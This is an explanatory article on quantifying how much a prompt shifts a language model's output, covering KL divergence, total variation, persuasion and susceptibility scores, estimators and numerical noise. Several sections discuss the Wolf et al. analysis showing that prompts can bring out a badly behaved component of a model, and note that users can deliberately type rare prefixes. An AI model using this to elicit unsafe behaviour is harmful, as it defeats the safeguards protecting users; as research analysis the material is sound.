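# How much a prompt can change a language model's output

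## Prompts, probabilities and the basic measures of difference

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and people steer them mostly through the prompt, which is the text they give the model to read, such as a question, an instruction, a few examples or a long document. The same model can write very different things after different prompts. We can define the size of this difference using concepts from probability theory that are decades older than the models, and we can estimate it and sometimes bound it.

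Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over strings, which are finite sequences of symbols from a fixed alphabet. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) starts from this definition, as most recent theory does. In practice the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers don't store a probability for every possible string. They train a network to predict the next token from the tokens before it, and the product of those predictions defines the model, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains. The probability of a complete text is the probability of its first token, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The last factor is the probability that the text stops there, since "end of text" is also a symbol.

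The prefix is the text that a model has already received or written when it makes a prediction. Suppose a model has read a question and begins its answer with "No" with probability 0.98. After "No", it stops half the time and otherwise adds an explanation. The prefix "No" then has probability 0.98, while the complete answer "No" has probability 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49.

A prompt is a prefix that someone else supplies. Conditioning the model on a prompt x means keeping only the strings that begin with x and rescaling their probabilities so that they again sum to one:

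p(next text is y | x) = p(text begins with xy) / p(text begins with x)

A prompt selects one of the many conditional distributions that a model already contains, without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a traditional way of making an assistant in these terms. Developers take a base model, which has learned only to continue documents, and put a transcript of an assistant behaving helpfully before the user's request. One such prompt contained fourteen conversations. The most probable continuation is then a helpful reply, without any retraining.

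### Three comparisons

Any measure of difference needs two distributions, and the literature on prompts uses at least three different pairs, often with the same symbols.

The most direct way to measure a prompt's effect is to compare the same model's output with and without it. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) measured how far the distribution of answers to a factual question moved when they put a sentence before the question. In six open models of different sizes, sentences that mentioned the person or place in question moved the answers more than sentences that did not. The difference was statistically significant for 95 to 100% of the open-ended questions, depending on the model, and for 83 to 100% of the yes–no questions.

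A researcher can also hold the text fixed and change the weights, by comparing two models on the same prefixes. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) do this in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* to measure how far fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose, has moved a model from its starting point. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare two models that are nominally the same. The software that generates answers during training and the software that updates the weights do their arithmetic slightly differently, so their predictions at a given prefix differ slightly.

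The remaining comparison is between a whole model and one component of it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) write a model as a mixture, which is a weighted sum of other distributions. One of these components behaves badly, and they track the distance between it and the whole model as the prompt gets longer.

One of these distances can rise while another falls. A prompt that moves a model far from its unprompted state may, by doing so, bring it close to one of its components. A large distance between two models also does not show how strongly either one responds to a prompt. The three distances are easy to confuse because their formulas are identical. A prompted model is itself a distribution over strings, so it can take either place in any formula that compares two models.

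### KL divergence and total variation distance

One small example, with invented probabilities, illustrates all the measures. A model must answer a question with Yes or No, with or without a prompt in front of the question.

| Answer | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| No | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of P from Q is the average, under P, of the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

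KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.72. Let P be the model with the prompt and Q the model without it. Yes is 30 times as probable under P, and the log of 30 is 3.40. No is less than half as probable under P, and the log of 0.40/0.98 is −0.90. Weighting these by P's own probabilities gives

KL(with‖without) = 0.60 × 3.40 − 0.40 × 0.90 ≈ 1.68 nats

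The other direction takes its weights from the unprompted model and turns the ratios upside down:

KL(without‖with) = 0.98 × 0.90 − 0.02 × 3.40 ≈ 0.81 nats

The asymmetry is easier to understand if the log ratio is treated as evidence. Suppose an observer sees one answer and has to judge whether the prompt was there. A Yes gives 3.40 nats of evidence for the prompt, and a No gives 0.90 nats against it. If the prompt was there, the observer sees a Yes 60% of the time and gains 1.68 nats of evidence for it on average. If it was not, the observer nearly always sees a No, which is weaker evidence. KL divergence is the average evidence that a sample gives for its true source, and it depends on which source that is.

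Du and colleagues put the prompted answers first, which is the direction that gives 1.68 here. KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 nats only when the two distributions are identical, meaning the added text did not change the model's answer probabilities. It has no upper limit. If the unprompted model had given Yes a probability of exactly zero, KL(with‖without) would be infinite, while the reverse direction would still be finite.

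Total variation distance, a simpler measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.58 + 0.58)/2 = 0.58. It is the same in both directions and always lies between 0 and 1. If the prompt is there half the time, the observer's best policy is to guess "prompt" after a Yes and "no prompt" after a No. That guess is right with probability (0.60 + 0.98)/2 = 0.79, which is one half plus half the total variation distance.

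Both measures weight outcomes by their probability, which can mislead anyone concerned with a rare outcome. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of some answer from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold increase. The total variation distance is 0.0099, and KL(with‖without) is about 0.036 nats. Both values look negligible, but for someone who runs the model a million times a day, the expected number of such answers rises from 100 to 10,000 a day.

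### From one step to a whole text

Real answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so nobody can list every possible answer. The chain rule makes KL divergence workable for language models. Under this rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum, over the steps, of the expected KL divergence between their next-step predictions. The probability of a text is the product of its next-step probabilities, so the log of the ratio of two text probabilities is a sum with one term per step. Averaging each term under P gives the KL divergence at that step, averaged over the prefixes that P would produce. Amini and colleagues state the result as a sum over all prefixes, each weighted by its probability under the first model.

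Suppose the model in the Yes/No example can add an explanation after its answer. Without the prompt, it does so half the time after either answer. With the prompt, it does so half the time after Yes and 90% of the time after No. The first step still contributes 1.68 nats. At the second step, the two distributions are the same after Yes and differ by 0.37 nats after No. The prompted model answers No 40% of the time, so the second step adds 0.4 × 0.37 ≈ 0.15 nats, for a total of 1.83. In the other direction, the divergence after No is 0.51 nats and the unprompted model answers No 98% of the time, so the second step adds 0.50 nats to the original 0.81, for a total of 1.31. The choice of direction therefore also determines which model's prefixes are used for the average, and a difference after No counts for much more when that model usually answers No.

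This average, the expected KL over prefixes, appears throughout the literature, measured per token or per sentence. Wolf and colleagues measure it per sentence, and call one distribution β-distinguishable from another when the average stays above β nats at every prefix length.

Small differences add up over a long text. Li and colleagues consider answers of 4,096 tokens in which the two models differ by at most 0.0001 nats at every prefix. By the chain rule, the total difference is then at most about 0.41 nats, a quarter of the difference the prompt made to the single Yes/No answer. Total variation distance has no such exact rule. Adding its values at each step gives only an upper limit on the distance between whole texts, and over thousands of steps that limit can pass 1, where it is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

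An average can also hide a large difference at a rare prefix. Li and colleagues prove this with two models that agree at every prefix except one, where they differ by one nat. If that prefix occurs with probability p, the divergence between whole texts is p nats. For a prefix that occurs once in a thousand texts, that is 0.001 nats, and no formula can recover the one-nat gap from that figure alone. This matters for prompts because a user can type the rare prefix on purpose.

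### The behaviour score

KL divergence and total variation distance register every change in a model's output, whether or not anyone cares about it. A prompt that makes a model write in French instead of English produces an enormous divergence and may leave its honesty untouched. To connect the measures to conduct, Wolf and colleagues introduce a behaviour score B(s), a number from −1 (bad) to +1 (good) for each piece of text s with respect to one kind of behaviour, such as politeness or agreeableness. A model's behaviour is the expected score, the average of B over what the model would write:

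B(model) = E[B(s)], with s drawn from p(· | prompt)

A large KL divergence allows a change in behaviour but does not imply one. In the example, if Yes is the harmful answer and scores −1, while No scores +1, the expected score is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 without the prompt and 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 with it. If both answers are equally acceptable and score +1, the expected score is 1 with or without the prompt, although the KL divergence is still 1.68 nats.

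Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their definition makes some simplifications. They score single sentences, although a long answer may be harmful as a whole. They also assume that every sentence has a true score, but in practice raters disagree and some behaviours are hard to define. Averaging the scores also hides how much they vary. A model that always writes neutral sentences and a model that alternates between the best and the worst both score 0. In one of their tests, the prompted chat version of Meta's Llama 2 produced a similar mixture, with some replies showing the bad behaviour and others trying to avoid it.

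### Why the question matters for a model's character

Developers try to give their assistants a stable character in two main ways. The first is training after the base-model stage, which changes the weights. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values that Anthropic trains its Claude models towards, and warns that the models' behaviour may not always match them. The second is a system prompt, fixed text placed before a conversation, which adjusts behaviour without retraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reports that training sets a personality more robustly than prompting does. Both methods set only a default, because the model also conditions on everything later in the conversation. Developers intend some of the resulting changes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes many defaults, including tone and style,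 as "overridable starting points" that users may shift, but says that only explicit instructions can change others, such as truthfulness.

Persona drift is a change in a model's manner that nobody asked for. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measured it with a version of the one-model comparison. They cut off recordings of long programming sessions at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. Another model graded each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the filler, which would be 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1. Text from unrelated sessions moved the models about as far, so the cause seems to be programming work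 in general rather than that particular session. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked models' internal activations through simulated conversations, found only slight drift in coding and the most in talk about therapy and philosophy. The two results may well be compatible, since a model can stay in character while it writes code and still answer a personal question differently afterwards. Later text can also reverse the drift. In *ContextEcho*, one short exchange restating the assistant's role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models it was tried on.

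## Choosing what to compare

Different measures show what one sentence does to one answer, how easily any text would change that answer, and whether two models write alike. Most are KL divergences, but the choice of which distributions to compare and what to average over can change the result ninefold for the same model and prompt.

### One prompt and one question

For a single piece of context, Du and colleagues define a persuasion score, which is the KL divergence of the model's answers with the context from its answers without it:

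persuasion = KL( p(answer | context, question) ‖ p(answer | question) )

In the Yes/No example, the prompt scores 1.68 nats. This is the best measure for checking whether one document or instruction made any difference. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) applies the same formula to pronouns. Each answer is either a feminine pronoun or not, so the sum has two terms, as in the Yes/No table. The reported figure is an average over many sentence templates.

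The output "without it" can mean either the model's answer to the bare question or an average of the model's answers over every context that could come before the question, weighted by how likely each context is. In the formal definition, p(answer | question) is the average. Suppose the only possibilities are the prompt and no prompt, and both are equally likely. The average probability of Yes is then 0.31, and the prompt's score drops from 1.68 nats to 0.18. The bare question is the better baseline for measuring the effect of one prompt, because the result does not depend on which other prompts the researcher had in mind. The averaged baseline is useful for many prompts, because it makes their average score equal to mutual information, a standard quantity.

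The measured change also depends on what counts as an answer. Du and colleagues use only the model's next token, because estimating the distribution of complete answers takes many samples. Two different answers that start with the same token then look identical, while "Paris" and "It is Paris" look different. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) use a coherent persuasion score to avoid this. They sample several complete answers with the context and several without it, and use another model to group the answers that mean the same thing. They then compute an average token distribution for each group. The score is the mean KL divergence over all pairs of a no-context group and a with-context group, with the no-context group as the first argument.

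The pairing can produce a positive score even when the context has no effect. Suppose the model gives the same two kinds of answer with and without the context, and the two kinds differ by 2 nats in either direction. The four pairs contribute 0, 2, 2 and 0, so the score is their average, 1 nat. The coherent score is therefore safer for comparing contexts than for deciding whether a context had any effect. Marjanović and colleagues used it to compare kinds of fact, and found that altered passages shifted the answers most for facts that had seldom or never changed. The false score probably does not explain that result, since it should be larger for disputed or changing facts, which should produce more groups of answers.

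### The average over many prompts

To compare questions or models instead of prompts, Du and colleagues average the persuasion score over a whole population of contexts and call the result susceptibility:

susceptibility(question) = Σ p(context) × persuasion(context, question) = I(context; answer | question)

I is the mutual information, the average information, in nats, that the context and the answer give about each other. Entropy is the average of −log probability and measures how uncertain an answer is. Susceptibility is the entropy of the averaged answers minus the average entropy of the answers given the context. If the prompt is present half the time, the averaged Yes/No answers have an entropy of 0.62 nats. The entropy is 0.67 nats with the prompt and 0.10 without it, an average of 0.39, so susceptibility is 0.23 nats. Susceptibility cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged answers,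 and equals it only when the context determines the answer.

Du and colleagues wrote 600 contexts for each of 122 topics and asked about both real and invented people, places and works. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, susceptibility was significantly lower for real names than for invented ones on 73 topics for open-ended questions and on 61 for yes–no questions. This fits the idea that context changes a model's answers less when the model has more prior knowledge. But susceptibility is an average over the chosen contexts, so it always depends on that choice and can be low even when one context has a large effect. If one context in 600 scores 3 nats and the others score about 0, the average is 0.005.

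A pool of 600 contexts also means running the model 600 times per question. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, replaced the pool with a calculation on the question alone. A model turns its input into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and they treat an added context as a shift δ in that list. For a small shift, a standard expansion gives

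KL ≈ ½ δᵀ J δ

J is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how steeply the log-probabilities of the answers change as the input numbers change, and software can compute it from the model's gradients. If the shifts δ from different contexts have mean m and covariance S, the average of δᵀJδ is Tr(SJ) + mᵀJm, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Liu and colleagues set m to zero and S to the identity matrix, which treats the shifts as equally spread in every direction and zero on average. They also drop the constant ½, leaving Tr(J), which doesn't depend on the contexts being compared.

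They acknowledge that this assumption has no theoretical motivation, so the support for the estimate is experimental. On Llama 3 8B, the estimate took 20 minutes for 48,800 questions, instead of the 10 hours needed to sample 128 contexts per question, and it was 70 times faster than sampling 256 contexts. For the instruction-tuned version of that model, the estimate's rank correlation with the sampled value was 0.76 on open-ended questions and 0.47 on yes–no questions. Across the 14 models they tested, the yes–no correlation fell as low as 0.18. The sampled values also showed a small but consistent difference between real and invented names, which the estimate did not show.

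Tr(J) also doesn't measure the effect in nats. Sampled susceptibility was 0.27 for question-and-answer prompts and 1.05 for sentence completions, while the Fisher estimates were 0.04 and 0.14, so the two measures matched only in order. The Fisher estimate can also be far off for large effects, because the expansion assumes small shifts. Suppose a single number controlled the Yes/No answer, the log of the ratio of the probability of Yes to that of No. The prompt shifts that number by 4.30 and J is 0.02 × 0.98, so the formula gives about a ninth of the true 1.68 nats. The Fisher estimate is good for ranking thousands of open-ended questions, but it can't replace a measured divergence in a bound.

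### Movement towards a chosen answer

KL divergence gives the size of a change and not its direction. Suppose a model rates a film from 0 to 9, and uses only three of the ratings:

| | Rating 1 | Rating 5 | Rating 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After a glowing review | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| After a hostile review | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both reviews have a persuasion score of 1.46 nats, although they push the rating in opposite directions. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, deal with this by measuring distance from a target that the user chooses. They use the Wasserstein distance W, the least total cost of turning one distribution into another, where moving probability between two answers costs the amount moved times a distance between those answers. The targeted persuasion score is the distance to the target before the context minus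 the distance after it:

targeted score = W( p(answer | question), target ) − W( p(answer | context, question), target )

If the target is a rating of 9 with certainty, W is the average gap between the model's rating and 9. Nguyen and colleagues divide this gap by 9 to keep it between 0 and 1. The result is 0.44 without a review, 0.13 after the glowing review and 0.76 after the hostile one. The targeted scores are therefore +0.31 for the glowing review and −0.31 for the hostile one.

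The user chooses how to measure the distance between answers. For ratings it can be the numerical gap, and for words it can be a difference in meaning measured by another model. The basic version treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, so the score is just the change in the target's probability. In the Yes/No example, that is +0.58 for Yes. In the film example, it is +0.7 for the glowing review but 0 for the hostile one, because the hostile review leaves the probability of a 9 at 0.1 even though the typical rating falls sharply. The basic version works well for questions with one right answer, but the distance-based version is better for scales.

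Nguyen and colleagues argue from the definitions that the KL score lacks direction. Their experiments mostly compare the targeted score with a cruder measure, the single answer that the model prints. In one experiment, they gave Qwen 2.5 models nine positive reviews and one negative review of the same film, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. By the distance-based score, the orderings with the negative review first or last were unusual in all four model sizes. The printed ratings showed no such pattern.

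A signed score shows whether a prompt moved a model towards a target or away from it. In another experiment, a Qwen model rated sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right, with the experts' average rating as the target. Five worked examples in the prompt moved the model towards the experts on social issues, by 0.062 on average, and away from them on economic issues, by 0.072. A KL divergence would have been positive in both cases. Detailed definitions of left and right moved the model towards the experts on both kinds of issue, but by less than 0.02.

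This approach requires someone to list the possible answers and say how far apart they are. That works for ratings and multiple-choice questions, but it works for free text only if similar answers are first sorted into a few categories. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues used only the next token, as Du and colleagues did.

### When the top answer stays the same

Many studies check only whether the model's most probable answer changes. Liu and colleagues point out that this can miss large changes in probability, because a context can cut an answer from 95% to 51% and still leave it the most probable. If there is only one alternative, that is a divergence of 0.80 nats.

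Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, worked out what a comparison of printed answers can establish. They wanted the KL divergence between a model's output with ten retrieved documents and its output with one of the ten removed, but their software gave no token probabilities. They assume greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Consider the first position at which the two answers differ, and suppose that with all ten documents the model gave its chosen token a probability of at least 1 − ε. After the removal a different token was on top, so the original token had a probability of at most ½. The total variation distance between the two predictions is therefore at least ½ − ε. Pinsker's inequality says that KL divergence is at least twice the square of total variation distance, and so

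KL ≥ 2(½ − ε)²

If the model was 90% sure of its token, the removal made a difference of at least 0.32 nats at that position.

The reverse does not hold, so an unchanged answer is no evidence that a document had no influence. In the paper's counterexample, a token has a probability of 0.9 with the document and 0.6 without it, and the only other possible token has the rest. The model prints the same answer both times, but the divergence is 0.226 nats (the paper gives 0.092, an arithmetic error). The condition on confidence also matters, because a model that moves from 51% to 49% on one of two answers will print a different answer with a divergence of less than 0.001 nats.

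This may partly explain why Du and colleagues found only a loose link between their score and the printed answers. Contexts that swayed the model's answer had significantly higher persuasion scores than the rest for 59% of open-ended questions but only 34% of yes–no questions.

### Two models, and the definitions of β

Comparing two models requires a set of prefixes. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the same prompts for every model, samples answers from the first model of each pair, and averages the KL divergence over the prompts. A shared set is the natural choice for comparing many models, provided the prompts resemble the ones people will use.

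Wolf and colleagues use no outside prompts. In their definition the first distribution writes the prefixes as well. A distribution P is β-distinguishable from a distribution Q if, for every n > 0,

E[ KL( P(· | s₁…sₙ) ‖ Q(· | s₁…sₙ) ) ] > β, with the sentences s₁…sₙ drawn from P

The dot stands for the next sentence. P is β-undistinguishable from Q if the same expectation is less than β. The two terms are not opposites. If the expected divergence lies between 5 and 8 nats at every length, P is both 4-distinguishable and 9-undistinguishable from Q. If it is 3 nats at some lengths and 8 at others, P is neither 5-distinguishable nor 5-undistinguishable.

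A stricter version of the definition compares what models produce after a prefix. P is β-prompt-distinguishable from Q if, for every prefix s₀ whose last sentence has a negative behaviour score, P(· | s₀) is β-distinguishable from Q(· | s₀). β-prompt-undistinguishable is defined the same way, with the inequality reversed. The prefix must end with a badly behaved sentence because two distributions that differ in one kind of behaviour may give similar text on a neutral subject. Wolf and colleagues checked this with a neutral prefix and a pair of models, one tuned towards bad behaviour and one not. The divergence was lower during the neutral text and rose to about 20 nats once a badly behaved sentence appeared.

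In these definitions, P is the badly behaved component and Q is the well-behaved component, not the whole model. If Q were the whole model, β-distinguishability could not last as the text got longer. If the bad component has weight α in the mixture, the whole model gives every text at least α times the probability that the component gives it. The log of the ratio of the component's probability to the whole model's is then at most log(1/α), and so is the KL divergence of the component from the whole model, however long the text. For α of one in a million, this limit is 13.8 nats. By the chain rule, the expected divergence added by the next sentence can then exceed 2 nats at no more than six text lengths. The divergence between two components has no such limit, so they can remain distinguishable however long the text gets.

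### Choices that change the number

The measured divergence between two models depends on who wrote the prefixes, the text from which the models predict what comes next. Suppose model A opens with a French sentence once in a thousand texts and in English otherwise, while model B opens in French nine times out of ten. Their predictions for the second sentence are identical after an English opening, but B's diverges from A's by 1.68 nats after a French one. The average divergence is 0.0017 nats over A's openings, which makes the models look the same, but 1.51 nats over B's. Only the second figure is a term in the chain rule for KL(B‖A), which uses B's prefixes. The first measures how much would change if B took over texts that A had begun. The prefixes should come from whoever will write them in practice.

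In a KL divergence, the first distribution should be the one that produces the text under study. For a prompt's effect, this is usually the prompted model. For a rare behaviour, it is the component of the model that shows the behaviour. KL(component‖model) is at most log(1/α), where α is the component's weight in the model, but KL(model‖component) is infinite if the model can write even one text that the component cannot.

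The chain rule converts between per-token and per-sentence measurements, but only if the length of a "sentence" is known. Wolf and colleagues measured their per-sentence β on 8-token continuations, so their 20 nats is an average of 2.5 nats per token. A β measured on 25-token sentences can be compared with theirs only after dividing each β by the number of tokens in its sentences.

A large average divergence per token may reflect a change in layout or style with very little change in content. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studies a training method in which a model that has seen extra material, such as a worked solution, teaches the same model without it. Much of the divergence between the two versions fell on punctuation, the word "the", formatting marks and opening words such as "Let" and "So".

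A comparison can average over prefixes or hold for every prefix, and the claim being made determines which is needed. The definition of β-distinguishability averages over prefixes. The prompted version must hold for every prefix that ends in bad behaviour, but it averages over what follows. Wolf and colleagues state the condition for every prefix, with no averaging, in an appendix where they let the divergence shrink as the text grows. An average is enough to prove that some prompt brings out a behaviour. If the log ratio of two components averages 30 nats over prompts drawn from one of them, at least one of those prompts must reach 30 nats. The theorem on prompt length uses this step. Proving that no prompt brings out the behaviour requires an upper limit on the log ratio at every prefix a user could type, including prefixes that neither component would ever produce.

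## Estimating the difference from a model's probabilities

A sample of texts is enough to estimate KL(P‖Q) for two distributions P and Q. For a prompt's effect, P is again the model with the prompt and Q the model without it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a text from P, token by token.
2. Run both models on that text and record the next-token probabilities at every position. For a prompt's effect, put the prompt before the text in one run and leave it out in the other.
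3. At each position, compute a difference from the two sets of probabilities, and add up the differences over the text.
4. Repeat with new texts and average the totals.

Each prefix is the start of a sampled text, so the prefixes come from P automatically. For the per-sentence divergence in the definition of β, the sum in step 3 covers only that sentence. Nobody can sample directly from an unwanted component, so when P is one, researchers sample from a fine-tuned model instead. They can also use texts from another model R, weighting each text by P(text)/R(text), but *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) warns that these weights often make the estimate highly variable, especially when R produces texts that P rarely would.

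### The two estimators

The plain Monte Carlo estimator uses only the sampled token y in step 3:

plain difference = log [P(y | prefix) / Q(y | prefix)]

The full-vocabulary estimator uses the full difference, which is the exact KL divergence between the two predictions, summed over every token in the vocabulary.

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they average to the true value over many repetitions. At any prefix, the KL divergence is the average log ratio under P, so the plain difference averages to the full one. By the chain rule, summing the full differences and averaging over prefixes drawn from P gives the KL divergence between whole texts.

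The Yes/No model that sometimes adds an explanation shows how much the two can vary:

| Text | Probability under P | Plain total | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with or without an explanation | 0.60 | 3.40 | 1.68 |
| No, with an explanation | 0.36 | −0.31 | 2.05 |
| No, without an explanation | 0.04 | −2.51 | 2.05 |
| Average | | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.97 | 0.18 |

The plain total depends on which token was sampled at each step, while the full total depends only on which prefixes were sampled. Getting a standard error of 0.1 nats takes about 390 texts with the plain estimator and about 4 with the full one. The plain estimate can also be negative, although a KL divergence cannot. Here the total is negative for 40% of single texts, and the average is negative for 16% of two-text samples. A negative estimate means the sample is too small, and the remedy is to draw more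 texts. Replacing the estimate with zero would bias the average upwards.

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews and a version fine-tuned to write positive ones. They took 512 prompts of 2 to 8 tokens and drew 4,000 continuations of each from the fine-tuned version. Both estimators averaged 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats for the plain estimator and 0.11 for the full estimator, so the plain estimator needs about twice as many samples for the same precision. The full estimator takes little extra computation, because a model calculates probabilities for its whole vocabulary anyway.

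They also give a theorem that the full estimator never has higher variance than the plain one. The proof treats positions as independent, so the result holds at each position but can fail for whole texts. Suppose P writes either "A" or "B C", each half the time, and Q writes each of them a tenth of the time. Q begins with B 90% of the time, but then continues with C only one time in nine. Both texts have a log ratio of log 5, so the plain estimator always gives 1.61 nats, while the full one gives 0.51 after A and 2.71 after B. Log ratios at different positions probably rarely cancel out like this in practice. In the film-review experiment, the full estimator had the lowest spread consistently across prompts.

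Many training libraries use a third estimator, which John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds Q(text)/P(text) − 1 to the plain log ratio so the result never goes below zero. The added term should average zero, but in this experiment the estimate was 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability and the spread to rare texts that are far more probable under Q than under P.

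### Missing probabilities

The full estimator needs a lot of data. Qwen models have 151,643 tokens in their vocabulary, so a 1,000-token text involves about 152 million probabilities per model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) lists smaller records, such as a few extra sampled tokens at each position or only the most probable tokens. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the top 16 tokens accounted for most of the probability.

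Users of a commercial model often can't get its full set of probabilities for each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities, and those endpoints returned between 5 and 20 per token.

The simplest way to handle a short list is to merge all the unlisted tokens into one outcome, "other". Merging outcomes can never raise a KL divergence, so the result is a lower limit on the true value. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) also considers spreading the leftover probability evenly over the unlisted tokens, but for the KL divergence this gives the same number. Both methods miss changes among the unlisted tokens. If a prompt makes one unlisted token a hundred times as probable and the others slightly less probable,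 the total probability of "other" may not change at all.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives an unbiased alternative. It computes the listed tokens' part of the sum exactly and adds the sampled token's log ratio when that token is not on the list. This works only if the API gives the sampled token's probability under both models. An API that returns probabilities only for text it has just generated cannot score text from another model, or rescore its own text without the prompt.

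Without any probabilities, a researcher has to count how often each answer appears. The KL divergence of the true distribution from these frequencies is infinite until every possible answer has appeared at least once, as *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) points out. Adding one to every count keeps it finite. For N samples and K possible answers, *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that counting Q's answers this way raises the average estimate by at most log[(N + K)/(N + 1)]. With 1,000 samples, this limit is 0.001 nats for a yes–no question, but 5.0 nats for a choice among all of Qwen's tokens. The proof doesn't limit how much the method can underestimate the divergence. The estimate is finite even when the true divergence is infinite, so a researcher can't tell from the estimate alone that the true value is infinite.

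Ordinary settings can produce true zeros. Many services sample only from the k most probable tokens. If P uses the top 30 and Q the top 20, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, however little probability the extra ten tokens hold. The best fix is to compare the predictions before this filter. If that is impossible, total variation distance still works, as Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. It equals the average of max(0, 1 − Q(text)/P(text)) over texts from P, and each term lies between 0 and 1, so no single text can dominate the average. For texts of n tokens and an error of ε, their method needs on the order of n/ε² queries if the interface returns full probabilities. If it returns only samples, the method needs about n²K/ε², where K is the number of tokens possible at each step. For 100-token texts and K = 20, that is about 2,000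 times as many queries as with full probabilities.

Two models with different tokenizers split the same text into different tokens, so they have no shared list of tokens to sum over. The plain estimator still works, because it needs only the probability of the whole text under each model. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* uses these probabilities to approximate the KL divergence as half the variance of the log ratio over a fixed set of texts. Each model needs to score each text only once, however many pairs of models there are. The approximation suits similar models. For the first Yes/No answer, it gives 2.2 nats, while the true divergence is 1.68. Whole-text scores also have a small error, because the same string can usually be split into tokens in several ways and the score normally covers only one.

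### Averages that depend on a few texts

Suppose one text in a thousand is long and has a log ratio of 500 nats, while every other text has a log ratio of 0.1 nats. The true divergence is 0.6 nats. A sample of 500 texts has a 61% chance of including none of the rare texts, in which case the estimate is 0.1 nats with a standard error of zero. If the sample includes one, the estimate is 1.1 nats. The full estimator may do no better, since it removes the randomness from sampling each token but still depends on which prefixes were sampled. Price and colleagues point out that the variance can even be infinite, in which case the usual standard error is meaningless.

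Researchers can often spot the problem by plotting the average as the sample grows, or by checking how much of the total comes from the 1% of texts that contribute most. Neither check can detect a kind of text that is missing from the sample. *Language Model Maps* raises the lowest 2% of its log-likelihoods to a floor, which steadies the averages. This is reasonable for mapping many models but wrong for studying rare behaviour, because the extreme texts may be the ones that matter. Sampling the rare case on purpose and reporting it separately is safer.

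### The noise floor

Two runs of the same model on the same text can give different probabilities, because rounding depends on the number format, the software and even which other requests share the batch. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 short questions. They ran the same weights with nine kernels, which here means versions of the software that runs the model, and compared the predictions for the first token of the answer. These are four of the comparisons with a 32-bit reference:

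| Kernel | Largest logit change | Total variation | KL (nats) | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.033 | 0.0012 | 0.00001 | 0.6% |
| BF16 | 0.257 | 0.010 | 0.0008 | 1.8% |
| BF16 with 8-bit weights | 0.97 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 4.4% |
| BF16 with unfused attention | 2.07 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 7.4% |

FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 rounds more coarsely. Unfused attention also rounds some intermediate results that the usual method keeps in full. All columns but the last are averages over the questions. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so what matters is the spread s, the largest change minus the smallest. At the ordinary sampling temperature of 1, Wu and Xu prove that

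total variation ≤ tanh(s/4) ≤ s/4  and  KL ≤ s²/8

If no logit moves by more than e, then s is at most 2e, so total variation is at most e/2 and KL divergence is at most e²/2. None of the 7,000 comparisons, which covered 14 pairs of kernels on 500 questions each, violated the bounds.

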